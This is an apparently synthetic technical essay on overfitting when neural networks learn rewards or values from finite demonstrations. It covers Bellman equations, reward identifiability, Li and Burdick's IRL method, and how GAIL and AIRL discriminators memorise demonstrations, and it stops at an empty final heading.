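# Overfitting in neural networks that learn rewards and values from a finite set of observed trajectories

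## What is learned from observed trajectories, and what overfitting means here

People often find it easier to demonstrate a task than to write down what counts as doing it well. Researchers therefore train neural networks on records of behaviour. Some of these networks estimate a reward function, which scores how desirable each situation is at that moment. Others estimate a value function, which predicts how much reward will follow from the situation. Inferring a reward function from observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), whereas ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect a reward that somebody has already specified. Every record of behaviour is finite, and a flexible network can match the record closely but still be wrong about situations outside it. Overfitting means fitting the observed data in a way that makes predictions or behaviour worse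 on other cases.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to drive across a city as quickly as possible and can learn from a few of an expert driver's routes. Suppose all of those routes start north of the river, but the robot has to start south of it.

The robot's *state* is its situation, here the intersection where it stands. An *action* is something it can do there, such as turning left. A *transition* is the resulting change of state. Traffic and closed roads make outcomes uncertain, so action a leads from state s to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions in each state. A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of states and actions, and a *demonstration* is a trajectory that the expert produced.

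In this city, a sensible reward for driving along a road is minus the number of minutes it takes. The *value* of an intersection is the sum of all future rewards under some policy, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. The *Q-function* gives the same sum for a state and a given first action. Suppose the left road out of an intersection takes 2 minutes and leads to a place with value −5, while the right road takes 4 minutes and leads to a place with value −2. With γ = 0.9, turning left has a Q-value of −2 + 0.9 × (−5) = −6.5, and turning right has a Q-value of −4 + 0.9 × (−2) = −5.8. Turning right is the better choice because its Q-value is higher, even though its immediate reward is lower.

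That calculation is one application of the Bellman optimality equation. In words, the best total obtainable after an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted best total obtainable from wherever the action leads, averaged over the possible outcomes:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

The star marks the best achievable values, and the value of a state is the largest Q-value available there, $V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$. Some papers instead count the reward on arrival in the next state. For example, *A Function Approximation Method for Model-based High-Dimensional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Burdick, 2017) puts r(s′) inside the sum. In both versions, each state's value depends on the values of its successors, so a wrong value at one intersection also distorts the values of the intersections that lead to it.

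A policy that only copies the expert's turns has no examples to follow south of the river. Gammelli and colleagues present IRL as the more general alternative, because the robot might learn a preference for roads with higher speed limits or fewer stop signs, and that preference applies anywhere. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) states the assumption behind this approach, which is that the expert has a reward function that would produce the desired behaviour in the new environment if a planner used it there. But a reward for driving on exactly the roads the expert used would explain the northern routes just as well, and it would be useless in the south.

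### Three kinds of data

Demonstrations contain states and actions but no rewards. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the IRL problem as finding the reward function that best explains such trajectories, given everything else about the environment. The network usually takes in a state, or a state and an action, and outputs one number, the estimated reward. Training adjusts the network to make the demonstrated actions likely for an agent pursuing that reward. Li and Burdick's network instead outputs the reward of a state plus its discounted value, r(s) + γV*(s), and they then use the transition probabilities to recover the reward. In other methods, the network is a discriminator trained to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and its output serves as the reward.

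A person or an automated judge compares two trajectories and says which is better, though neither has to be good. The network trained on these comparisons, called a reward model, scores each step or a whole trajectory, and training pushes the preferred trajectory's score above the other's. Each comparison records which trajectory was preferred but not by how much.

Each entry in logged experience holds a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. Because the reward is already recorded, the network estimates long-term value instead, typically by outputting a Q-value for each available action. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) gives the usual training loss as the squared difference between the network's Q-value and a target. This difference is called the temporal difference (TD) error. The target is the recorded reward plus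 the discounted best Q-value in the next state. A copy of the network supplies that next-state Q-value, so the network is trained partly to match its own estimates even though the rewards are recorded.

### Capacity and the generalisation gap

*Capacity* is the range of functions that a network can fit in practice, given its architecture, regularisation and training. *Regularisation* is any added penalty, noise or constraint that narrows this range. A penalty on large weights is a common example. The *training loss* measures error on the data used to fit the network, and the *held-out loss* measures error on data kept back. The *generalisation gap* is the difference between performance on the training data and on new data.

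A large gap between training loss and held-out loss is a warning sign, but the gap alone is not enough to tell which of two networks predicts better. If a small network has a training loss of 0.30 and a held-out loss of 0.35, and a bigger one has 0.10 and 0.25, the bigger network is the better predictor because its held-out loss is lower, even though its gap is three times as large.

Parameter count is only a rough measure of capacity. A look-up table with one entry for each of 10,000 states can represent any reward function on those states, but a network with 10,000 weights generally cannot, because the states share weights and so changing the output at one state shifts the output at others. In states with no data, the table's entries keep their initial values, while the network extends patterns from the visited states. Weight penalties and early stopping can reduce what a network fits without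 removing any parameters.

Gammelli and colleagues offer the standard advice for networks that copy an expert's actions: the model should be expressive enough to capture the behaviour, but not so complex that it overfits. Theory for very large reward networks has concentrated on whether training reaches an optimum. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, prove that their IRL algorithm reaches a globally optimal reward and policy for certain network structures. An optimum of the training problem does not guarantee that the learned reward is correct in places the observed trajectories don't cover.

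### Why the supervised-learning picture is incomplete

The definitions above come from supervised learning, in which a network trains on inputs paired with correct answers. The textbook case assumes that the examples are independent of one another and that new cases come from the same source, but neither assumption holds for trajectories.

One hundred routes of fifty steps each give 5,000 recorded decisions, but far fewer independent pieces of evidence. If every route crosses the same bridge, the record contains very little information about the other bridges, however many crossings it includes. Neighbouring steps also resemble each other, so randomly splitting single steps between the training and held-out sets means testing the network on near-copies of its training data. Arora and Doshi suggest withholding whole demonstration trajectories instead. This is a better test, but if all the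 recorded routes are in the north, it still doesn't measure how well the network performs elsewhere.

A learner's actions also change the situations it encounters. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates an earlier result about policies trained to copy an expert. If such a policy errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, its expected number of mistakes over T steps of its own driving can be as high as T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 10 mistakes, whereas independent errors would give 0.1. Mistakes compound because one wrong turn takes the learner to a street the expert never drove, where its next choice is less reliable. The bound describes the worst case, and it is tight because on some problems the number of extra mistakes grows with the square of T.

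How much this matters in practice depends on *coverage*, meaning how much of the relevant state and action space the trajectories visit. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that a learner can avoid compounding errors when the expert's data provide sufficient coverage. Coverage also affects how to interpret experiments on network size. Li and Burdick found that larger networks recovered the reward more accurately in a simulated grid of 10,000 states, but they trained on 200,000 trajectories of length 10 from random starting positions, or about 200 recorded steps per state on average. This is a much easier test than learning from a handful of routes across a city, because the data leave few states where the network has to guess.

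IRL is also difficult because nobody observes the true reward. A reward network can be checked only against the behaviour that the reward is supposed to explain, whereas a photograph classifier can be checked against labels. Arora and Doshi point out that many reward functions can explain the same demonstrations, including one that is zero everywhere, under which every action is equally good. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) similarly notes that behaviour typically identifies the reward only partially, because many pairs of rewards and values lead to the same policy. A low held-out loss in IRL therefore means that the network predicts the expert's actions well on similar routes, but the learned reward may still be wrong.

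Finally, a policy is usually trained or chosen to score highly on the learned function, and this turns scattered errors into systematic ones. Suppose ten unvisited roads are equally good, and a network independently overrates or underrates each by one point with equal chance. Its average error is zero, but a policy that takes the highest-rated road will pick an overrated one about 99.9% of the time, since only one of the ten needs to be overrated. Korkmaz traces part of the overestimation of Q-values to this effect, following a result by van Hasselt that the expected maximum of several noisy estimates differs from the maximum of their expectations.

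Optimisation thus pushes a policy towards states where there is little data and the network's estimates happen to be too high. A learned reward can look fine until someone trains a new policy on it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues note that earlier work mostly judged learned rewards by the final performance of agents trained alongside them. They reused learned reward models to train new policies from random starting weights and found failures that this evaluation can miss.

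### Three failures that share a name

Writers use "overfitting" for at least three different faults, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

*Fitting sampling noise* is the classic case. Suppose two northern roads are equally fast and the driver has no preference between them, but she happened to go left in all three recorded passes. Three passes would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance. A flexible network can still infer a strong preference for the left road. More routes from the same driver would correct this, and withheld routes would tend to expose it, because she goes right on some of them.

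*Fitting the demonstrator's mistakes* is different because the pattern in the data is real. The driver always takes the old ring road because she has never heard of the new bypass, and the network learns to treat the ring road as desirable in itself. Training on more of her routes reinforces the error. Testing on withheld routes does not reveal it, because they contain the same habit, and a network that reproduces the habit will score better on them than one that does not. What counts as a mistake also depends on how rational the expert is assumed to be. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* lists methods that assume near-optimal behaviour and others that assume random choices weighted towards higher Q-values. Li and Burdick seem to have something like this failure in mind when they warn that a higher-capacity network may overfit the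 observed actions. They say the choice of network should depend on how well the observed motion matches the true one, but do not say how to measure that match.

South of the river, the network is *assigning arbitrary values where there are no data*. It outputs a number for every southern road, whether or not the data bear on that road, and the number depends on the architecture, the random starting weights and the regulariser. This is overfitting only in a loose sense, because the network may not have fitted any noise or mistakes, and its loss on withheld northern routes may be very low. A few southern routes would help much more than another thousand northern ones, which would help only to the extent that the south resembles the north.

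Shrinking the network is a reasonable response to sampling noise. It may also smooth away a demonstrator's occasional slips, but it is unlikely to remove a habit as regular as taking the ring road. A smaller network's estimates for the southern roads depend more heavily on what it fitted in the north. Whether this improves them depends on whether the two halves of the city are alike in the relevant ways.

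## How a network is fitted to observed actions, and what the data leave undetermined

Li and Burdick developed their method for recordings of people operating a surgical robot, in which each state is a list of 38 positions and velocities. Most IRL algorithms were too slow for such data because they repeatedly adjust the reward slightly, solve the planning problem again to predict how an agent with the new reward would behave, and compare the prediction with the demonstrations. Li and Burdick removed the planning step. Their method is simple enough that one can work out by hand which parts of a learned reward the recorded actions determine, and this helps in judging their warning about high-capacity networks.

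### One network for reward plus value

The network outputs the reward for arriving in a state s plus the discounted value of carrying on from there:

$$f(s) = r(s) + \gamma V^*(s)$$

Given f and the transition probabilities, the Q-value of an action is the average of f over the states the action may lead to. The largest Q-value gives the value of the state, and the reward is what remains of f after subtracting the discounted value:

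$$Q^*(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,f(s')$$

$$V^*(s)=\max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

$$r(s)=f(s)-\gamma\,\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,f(s')$$

Suppose an intersection has f = 3, and its two roads lead to intersections where f = 2 and f = 0.5. The Q-values of the two roads are 2 and 0.5, so the value of the first intersection is 2. With γ = 0.9, the reward at that intersection is 3 − 0.9 × 2 = 1.2.

These formulas satisfy the Bellman optimality equation whatever numbers the network outputs. Substituting the derived r and V* into r(s′) + γV*(s′) cancels the value terms and leaves f(s′), and averaging f(s′) over the possible outcomes gives Q*(s, a), as the equation requires. Even a network with random weights therefore describes a reward function and the values that are optimal for it. Conversely, when γ is below 1, every reward function has exactly one optimal value function and hence exactly one f. Choosing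 f therefore amounts to choosing a reward function, and because the Bellman equation excludes no candidate, only the recorded actions and the limits of the architecture can narrow the choice.

The method is much faster. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation*, a companion paper on the same method, timed a single training step on a grid of 9,025 states. A maximum-entropy algorithm that solves the planning problem at every step took almost six hours, while their network took 3.3 seconds. The programs ran on different software, but that can hardly explain a gap this large. However, the faster method needs the transition probabilities, at least around the visited states.

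Some algorithms take another shortcut, fitting a Q-function directly and then deriving a reward from it. In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) argue that such a reward can be inaccurate and hard to use in new environments, partly because the fitted Q-function does not strictly satisfy its Bellman equation. Li and Burdick's f always satisfies the equation exactly, but that does not guarantee the correct reward.

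### Fitting the network to the recorded actions

To connect f with the data, Li and Burdick assume the Boltzmann choice model. The agent picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value times a confidence parameter b:

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(b\,Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{\hat a}\exp\big(b\,Q^*(s,\hat a)\big)}$$

If b is 0, the agent chooses at random, and if b is very large, it almost always takes the best action. With b = 1, an agent facing the two roads above would take the better one about 82% of the time. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) calls this one of the most common models of how behaviour relates to reward.

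Training looks for the network weights θ that make the recorded actions most probable. The log-likelihood adds up one term for every recorded state and action:

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{(s,a)}\Big(b\,Q^*(s,a)-\log\sum_{\hat a}\exp\big(b\,Q^*(s,\hat a)\big)\Big)$$

Its gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, is

$$\nabla_\theta L=b\sum_{(s,a)}\Big(\nabla_\theta Q^*(s,a)-\sum_{\hat a}P(\hat a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta Q^*(s,\hat a)\Big)$$

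The gradient of each Q-value is the average gradient of f over the next states. Each recorded choice therefore pushes f up at the states the chosen action leads to. It also pushes f down at the states each available action leads to, including the chosen one, in proportion to the probability the model currently gives that action. If the model already gives the chosen action a probability of 0.82, the net push is small. If the network can adjust f at each state separately, the pushes balance when the predicted action frequencies match the recorded ones.

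If f is a weighted sum of fixed features, the log-likelihood is concave, so any local maximum that training finds is also a global maximum. This is not guaranteed for a network with several layers. Li and Burdick still prefer such a network because it handles non-linear rewards and high-dimensional states better, and their companion paper suggests training from several starting points to avoid a poor local optimum.

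The data cannot determine b, because only the product of b and the Q-values enters the formula. Doubling b and halving f everywhere gives the same probabilities. Researchers therefore set b before fitting, and a wrong value rescales the entire learned reward.

### What the likelihood leaves undetermined

Li and Burdick accept that many functions f fit the same recordings, but claim that all of them give the same optimal values and rewards for the observed state-action pairs once training has converged. This claim is too strong, even for a perfectly trained network with unlimited data from the visited states.

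The choice probabilities depend only on differences between Q-values at the same state. Adding a constant c to f everywhere raises every Q-value by c and leaves every probability unchanged. It also raises V* by c, so the recovered reward rises by c − γc = (1 − γ)c. With γ = 0.9 and c = 10, every reward rises by 1. This ambiguity does little harm in a task that continues indefinitely because, as *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, adding a constant to the reward does not change the optimal policy.

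A more serious gap concerns states that the agent could not have entered from any visited state, because f at such a state never appears in the likelihood. Suppose every recorded route begins at intersection A, and no road from a visited intersection leads back there. The roads out of A go to B, where f = 2, and to C, where f = 0.61. With enough recorded turns at A, the data determine the difference of 1.39 between f(B) and f(C). But the reward at A is f(A) − 0.9 × 2, and the data do not restrict f(A). Two networks could fit the recordings equally well even if one outputs f(A) = 1.8, which makes the reward 0, and the other outputs f(A) = 11.8, which makes it 10.

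Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, reach the same conclusion about a closely related type of agent. If the agent can never return to a state after leaving it, adding a constant to the rewards there does not affect its decisions.

Even where f does enter the likelihood, the data may determine it only relative to some other states. Say a second visited intersection, D, leads to E and F. The recorded turns reveal how B compares with C and how E compares with F. They reveal nothing about how B compares with E unless other choices connect the two pairs. If a new road later lets a driver choose between B and E, a planner using the learned reward will rely on an offset that came from the network's architecture and starting weights. The general condition is that a change δ(s) to f leaves the predicted choices unaltered exactly when

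$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\delta(s')$$

has the same value for every action a at each visited state s.

Knowing f at a state is not enough to determine its reward. The reward at B is f(B) minus the discounted value of B, and that value depends on f at the places B leads to. If no recorded route passes through B, the data may not restrict those values at all. A high f(B) could mean that B itself has a high reward or that it leads to places that do. Cao and colleagues call separating immediate from future rewards the fundamental challenge of IRL.

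A narrower version of Li and Burdick's claim holds. If the network is flexible enough to match the recorded frequencies, and the agent took every available action at least once in each visited state, all the best-fitting networks agree on the differences between actions' Q-values in each of those states, but they may disagree on the values themselves and on the rewards.

Li and Burdick make one assumption that reduces the ambiguity considerably, namely that the reward depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues count the unknowns when the reward may also depend on the action. With n states and k actions there are n × k unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities at each state must add up to 1. That leaves n rewards' worth of freedom. In a world with 10,000 states and 81 actions, 810,000 unknown rewards face 800,000 known quantities.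 Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v(s) whatsoever there is a reward that produces the observed policy and has v as its value function:

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Here π is the observed policy, and λ measures how strongly the agent favours randomness in its choices.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) give the corresponding result for the Boltzmann model. Two reward functions give the same Boltzmann policy exactly when they differ only by *potential shaping* and *S′-redistribution*. Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing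 the action's average reward. A state-only reward has 10,000 unknowns in the same world, so the 800,000 known quantities can in principle determine it up to a constant. Most of the reduction in ambiguity comes from assuming that the reward depends only on the state, and the recorded actions may not show whether that assumption is true.

The recovered reward also depends on how the agent values its future. Li and Burdick's agent chooses its current action noisily, but V* is calculated as if it will take the best action at every later step. They note that other formulas can replace the maximum, such as the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the Q-values, which the maximum-entropy method uses. If a state's two Q-values are 1.39 and 0, the maximum is 1.39 and the logarithm is 1.61. With b = 1, both versions have the same f and predict the same choices, but the state's reward differs by 0.9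 × 0.22, or about 0.2.

Observing the agent in a changed environment can resolve these ambiguities, but more recordings of the same choices would not. Cao and colleagues show that two policies for the same reward, observed under different discount factors or sufficiently different transition probabilities, can determine the reward up to a constant. They also warn that when the two environments are too similar, the equations for the reward are ill-conditioned, so small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the estimated reward.

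Without such extra data, an algorithm has to pick one reward from all those consistent with the expert's behaviour, and a neural network does this implicitly. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* calls these rewards the feasible set. The set is unbounded, its constraints apply only at the states the expert visits, and its rewards can lead to different policies in a new environment.

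### Ten visits to each state

So far the action probabilities at visited states were known exactly. In practice they are estimated from a limited number of choices, so they contain sampling noise. An example world has many visited states. Each offers two actions that lead to different next states, and no two visited states share a next state. The agent takes the better action with probability 0.8, b is 1, and the recordings contain ten visits to each state.

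Under the Boltzmann model, the difference in f between the two next states is the log odds of taking the better action, so the true difference is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. A network that can fit each state separately will match the recorded frequencies, so if the agent took the better action k times out of ten, the fitted difference is ln(k/(10 − k)).

| Times the agent took the better action | Share of states | Fitted difference in f |
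|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | no finite value |
| 9 | 26.8% | 2.20 |
| 8 | 30.2% | 1.39 |
| 7 | 20.1% | 0.85 |
| 6 | 8.8% | 0.41 |
| 5 or fewer | 3.3% | 0 or negative |

Suppose an agent chooses the better of two actions with probability 0.8, and ten of its choices are recorded in each state. Fitting these choices gives the correct difference in value between the actions in only about 30% of states, where exactly eight of the ten choices favour the better action. In another 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 10.7% of states, all ten choices favour the better action, so a larger estimated difference always makes the recorded choices slightly more probable. Training then keeps increasing the difference without limit, and its final value depends on when training stops.

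In a state where all ten observed choices agree, raising the fitted difference in value between the two actions from 5 to 10 improves the log-likelihood of those choices by less than 0.07. It increases the loss on new choices far more, because the agent will still take the other action a fifth of the time. The average loss per new choice is 0.50 at the true difference of 1.39, about 1.0 at a difference of 5, and about 2.0 at a difference of 10. Held-out actions from the same states would therefore reveal this form of overfitting quickly.

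The error also affects the state where the agent made the choice. The value of that state is the larger of the two f values. If the network places the two values evenly around zero, widening the difference from 1.39 to 10 raises the state's value from 0.69 to 5. If f at that state is unchanged and γ = 0.9, the state's recovered reward falls by about 3.9.

Better optimisation does not help here, because the network with the highest likelihood in this example is the overfitted one. Zhang and colleagues seek the highest possible likelihood on a finite set of demonstrations, though their analysis assumes a fixed bound on the reward, which would keep the fitted difference finite. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* handles the problem more directly by keeping every action's estimated frequency at or above a chosen minimum, so its estimator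 never takes the logarithm of zero. With a minimum of 0.01, ten identical choices would give a difference of about 4.6. This is still more than three times the true difference, and the minimum determines its size.

The more effective remedy is to pool the data from similar states. If 100 states with the same true probability share one estimate, that estimate is based on 1,000 choices. The standard error of the estimated probability drops from about 0.126 to 0.013, and the fitted difference will usually lie within about 0.16 of 1.39. The chance that all 1,000 choices agree is negligible. A network pools data in this way when its inputs describe the states by common features and it lacks the capacity to fit each state separately.

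Sharing an estimate across states introduces error if the states look alike but the agent behaves differently in them. Suppose that the agent takes the better action 95% of the time in half of the 100 states and 65% of the time in the other half. The pooled estimate is still close to 0.8 and the fitted difference close to 1.39, but the true differences are 2.94 and 0.62. More data will not correct a network that cannot distinguish the two groups. With ten visits per state, the pooled estimate may still be better than separate ones, but with thousands of visits separate estimates would clearly be better.

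Evidence can also be shared between tasks. In *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis*, Li and Burdick (2017) address the case where each task has only a handful of demonstrations, too few to estimate an accurate reward. They assume that each person has an underlying reward for every state and that task-specific behaviour depends mainly on a few key states. Recordings from all the tasks can then be used to estimate the underlying reward.

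### The simulations and the warning about capacity

Li and Burdick simulated 10,000 states arranged in a four-dimensional grid, with ten positions along each dimension. They placed several objects on the grid at random. Each object produced a positive or negative reward that decayed exponentially with distance, and the true reward of a state was the sum of these rewards. In each dimension the agent could move up, move down or stay still, so it had 3⁴ = 81 actions. The network received the distances from the current state to the objects.

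Networks of different sizes were trained to recover the true reward from trajectories generated with it. One set of networks had between three and eight layers, counting the input and output layers. The other set had a fixed depth and between ten and fifty hidden nodes. Accuracy was measured by the correlation between the recovered reward and the true one. Extra depth and extra width both improved accuracy, and width helped more. The same pattern appeared in a separate test, in which the network received the true reward of each state and had to learn the Q-values.

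These experiments do not test the paper's warning about high-capacity networks, because the simulation gave the network very little opportunity to overfit. Each state was visited about 200 times, which gives only about 2.5 observations for each of the 81 actions. But neighbouring states share most of their next states, unlike the states in the ten-visit example. An interior grid state is a possible next state for 81 states, so about 16,000 recorded choices bear on its f value. Even a look-up table would have had a good deal of evidence for each entry.

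Several other features of the design favoured large networks. The true reward was a smooth function of the distances that the network received as inputs. The trajectories came from the true reward, so they contained none of the systematic mistakes a human demonstrator might make. Because the agent could stay still or move to any neighbouring position, its choices linked the f values across the whole grid, and the data could determine the reward up to a constant. Accuracy was measured by correlation, which ignores constant shifts and changes of scale, so neither remaining ambiguity affected it. The experiment is good evidence that small networks can underfit a smooth reward when data are plentiful, but it does not show where larger networks begin to do harm.

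Li and Burdick's companion paper reports overfitting in a much smaller world. They placed two coloured objects on a 5 × 5 grid. A cell had a positive reward if it lay within three cells of the first colour and two cells of the second, a negative reward if it lay near the first colour only, and no reward otherwise. Their network had five layers. The first four had as many nodes as there were input features, and the last produced f.

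During training, the log-likelihood kept rising, but the correlation with the true reward reached a peak, then fell and settled at a lower level. Accuracy also did not rise steadily with the number of sample trajectories. Li and Burdick attribute both results to a large network overfitting the observed trajectories, which may not reflect the true reward perfectly. They suggest stopping training early.

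The rise and fall during training is the more convincing of the two observations because it matches the ten-visit example, where the fit keeps improving slightly as the estimates get worse. The uneven effect of sample size is harder to interpret. More trajectories from the same agent should reduce sampling noise on average, so a drop in accuracy with more data might come from chance differences between the samples or from a poor local optimum. The result shows that longer training can make the learned reward worse, but it does not show how much of the damage was due to the size of the network, because Li and Burdick did not report training a smaller one on the same trajectories. Early stopping is also difficult in practice, since Li and Burdick needed to know the true reward to locate the peak.

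### Surgical and clinical recordings

For the surgical experiment, Li and Burdick used recordings of novice, intermediate and expert operators tying knots, passing needles and suturing with a Da Vinci robot. They grouped the recorded accelerations into 10,000 possible actions and calculated the transitions from physical laws. They then trained the network on all the experts and measured its error on the other operators. The error fell as training went on and was lower for the intermediate operators than for the novices.

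This shows that a model of expert behaviour fits intermediate operators better than novices, which could be useful for scoring skill. It is weak evidence about the reward, because nobody knows a surgeon's true reward and a network that simply copied expert actions might separate the groups just as well. Training on all the experts also left none for testing, so a high error for a novice could mean either that the novice is less skilled or that the network has learned the habits of these particular experts and would do badly on a new expert too. The steady fall in test error suggests that training had not yet begun to worsen predictions for other people. The reward remains ambiguous, though, because the model compares 10,000 possible actions at each recorded state and the expert took only one of them.

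*Human motion analysis in medical robotics via high-dimensional inverse reinforcement learning* (Li and Burdick, 2020), the later journal version of this work, states the assumption behind such scoring, that an operator's or patient's skill is encoded in the reward function. The companion paper shows how difficult this assumption is to check with patients. Six people with spinal cord injuries moved in directions given by a physician while a sensor recorded their centre of pressure, once with electrical stimulation of the spine and once without. The model had 80,000 states, far more than such short sessions are likely to cover. Li and Burdick compared each learned reward with an ideal reward for moving in the instructed direction, and the correlations ranged from almost −1 to 0.76.

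These figures could reflect the patients' difficulty in moving, the limits of the data, or both. To compare the sessions with and without stimulation, Li and Burdick trained both networks from the same initial weights. This is sensible because the starting weights can matter a lot where data are scarce. The comparison is still not entirely fair, because a patient who moves differently under stimulation also visits different states, so the data leave the two networks unconstrained in different places.

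## Reward networks that give high reward only near the demonstrations

Li and Burdick's method needs the transition probabilities, which nobody can write down for most robots or video games. The usual alternative is to let a learner act, record what it does, and train the reward network on the difference between its behaviour and the expert's. This needs no model of the environment, but the network can tell the two behaviours apart by recognising the particular states in the demonstrations. It then gives high reward in those states and low reward everywhere else.

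### Raising reward on the demonstrations and lowering it elsewhere

Most of these methods descend from maximum-entropy IRL, which applies the Boltzmann idea to whole trajectories instead of single actions. A trajectory τ has a probability proportional to exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is its total reward under a network with weights ψ. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, give the loss for a set of expert trajectories as

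$$L(\psi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\text{expert}}\big[R_\psi(\tau)\big] + \log Z(\psi), \qquad Z(\psi)=\int \exp\big(R_\psi(\tau)\big)\,d\tau$$

The first term falls when the demonstrated trajectories get more reward. The second falls when all possible trajectories get less reward, with the most weight on those to which the model currently assigns high probability. Training therefore raises the reward on the demonstrations and lowers it on whatever else an agent pursuing that reward would do.

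Suppose a driver can reach a station by three equally good routes that share no roads, and picks one at random for each trip. A record of three trips will miss at least one route 78% of the time. A flexible network reduces its loss by making the missing route's reward ever lower, just as it widened the difference between two actions without limit when all ten recorded choices agreed.

In a large environment, Z covers too many trajectories to compute, so algorithms such as guided cost learning (GCL) estimate it from the trajectories of a learner that trains on the current reward. Training alternates between improving the learner's policy under the current reward and updating the reward network to score the demonstrations higher and the learner's latest trajectories lower.

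Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, turned the second step into a classification problem. Their method, known as GAIL, trains a discriminator D(s, a) to estimate the probability that a state and action came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon's own D is the probability that they came from the learner, but later papers mostly use the opposite convention.) The discriminator maximises

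$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\log D(s,a)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}\big[\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\big]$$

and the learner receives the reward −log(1 − D(s, a)), which is larger the more expert-like its behaviour appears. With equal numbers of examples from each side, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(s,a)=\frac{p_{\text{expert}}(s,a)}{p_{\text{expert}}(s,a)+p_{\text{learner}}(s,a)}$$

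If the learner matches the expert perfectly, D* is ½ everywhere they go, and the reward there is a constant 0.69. GAIL's discriminator can thus guide training without providing a reward that is usable afterwards.

Adversarial IRL (AIRL), which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, aims to leave a usable reward. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, describe its discriminator, which has a fixed form containing the learner's own policy π:

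$$D(s,a)=\frac{\exp\big(f(s,a)\big)}{\exp\big(f(s,a)\big)+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

In AIRL's discriminator D, only f is a trained network. The learner's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a | s). When the learner matches the expert, D is again ½, but f equals log π(a | s), so it is still higher for good actions than for bad ones. AIRL usually splits f into a reward for the state and a potential-shaping term to separate immediate reward from future value, and keeps only the reward for later use.

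### How a discriminator memorises a few demonstrations

In a continuous state space, a learner almost never reproduces a recorded state exactly. A flexible discriminator can therefore classify every training example correctly, with very low classification loss, by outputting a value near 1 in a tiny region around each recorded state and near 0 everywhere else.

Ho and Ermon acknowledge that IRL over all possible cost functions can easily overfit a finite dataset (a cost is a reward with the sign reversed). They prove that without any penalty on the cost function, IRL followed by reinforcement learning yields a policy that visits each state and action exactly as often as the expert does. When these frequencies are estimated from a few recorded trajectories, most are zero, so the learner has to avoid everything missing from the recordings. GAIL replaces exact matching with a smoother measure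 of difference, but it still allows any cost function that is negative everywhere, so only the discriminator's architecture and training can prevent memorisation.

If a discriminator outputs 0.99 at the recorded states and 0.01 elsewhere, the GAIL reward is 4.61 at the recorded states and 0.01 elsewhere, and the AIRL reward is 4.60 and −4.60, respectively. A learner that has not yet reached a recorded state therefore gets the same reward whatever it does. Reinforcement learning works by comparing the results of different actions, so this learner has no basis for preferring one action to another.

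A decomposition in *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* by Baram, Anschel and Mannor (2016) shows why the choice of action drops out. In the convention used here, the best discriminator satisfies

$$\frac{D^*(s,a)}{1-D^*(s,a)}=\frac{p(a\mid s,\text{expert})}{p(a\mid s,\text{learner})}\times\frac{p(s\mid\text{expert})}{p(s\mid\text{learner})}$$

The first ratio compares how the two behave in a state, and the second compares how often they visit it. If the expert never visits a state, the second ratio is zero there, so the product is zero for every action, including the one that leads back towards the expert's path.

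A constant reward can still change behaviour if episodes vary in length. GAIL's reward is always positive, so each additional step adds to the total. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) studied ten simulated robot tasks. In five of them, an episode can end early, for example because the robot falls over or drops a pen. GAIL's reward did much better than the alternatives on these five tasks until the researchers added an explicit end state to remove the advantage of surviving longer. They concluded that much of the learning had come from the bias toward longer episodes and not from imitating the expert.

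### Showing the discriminator unseen trajectories

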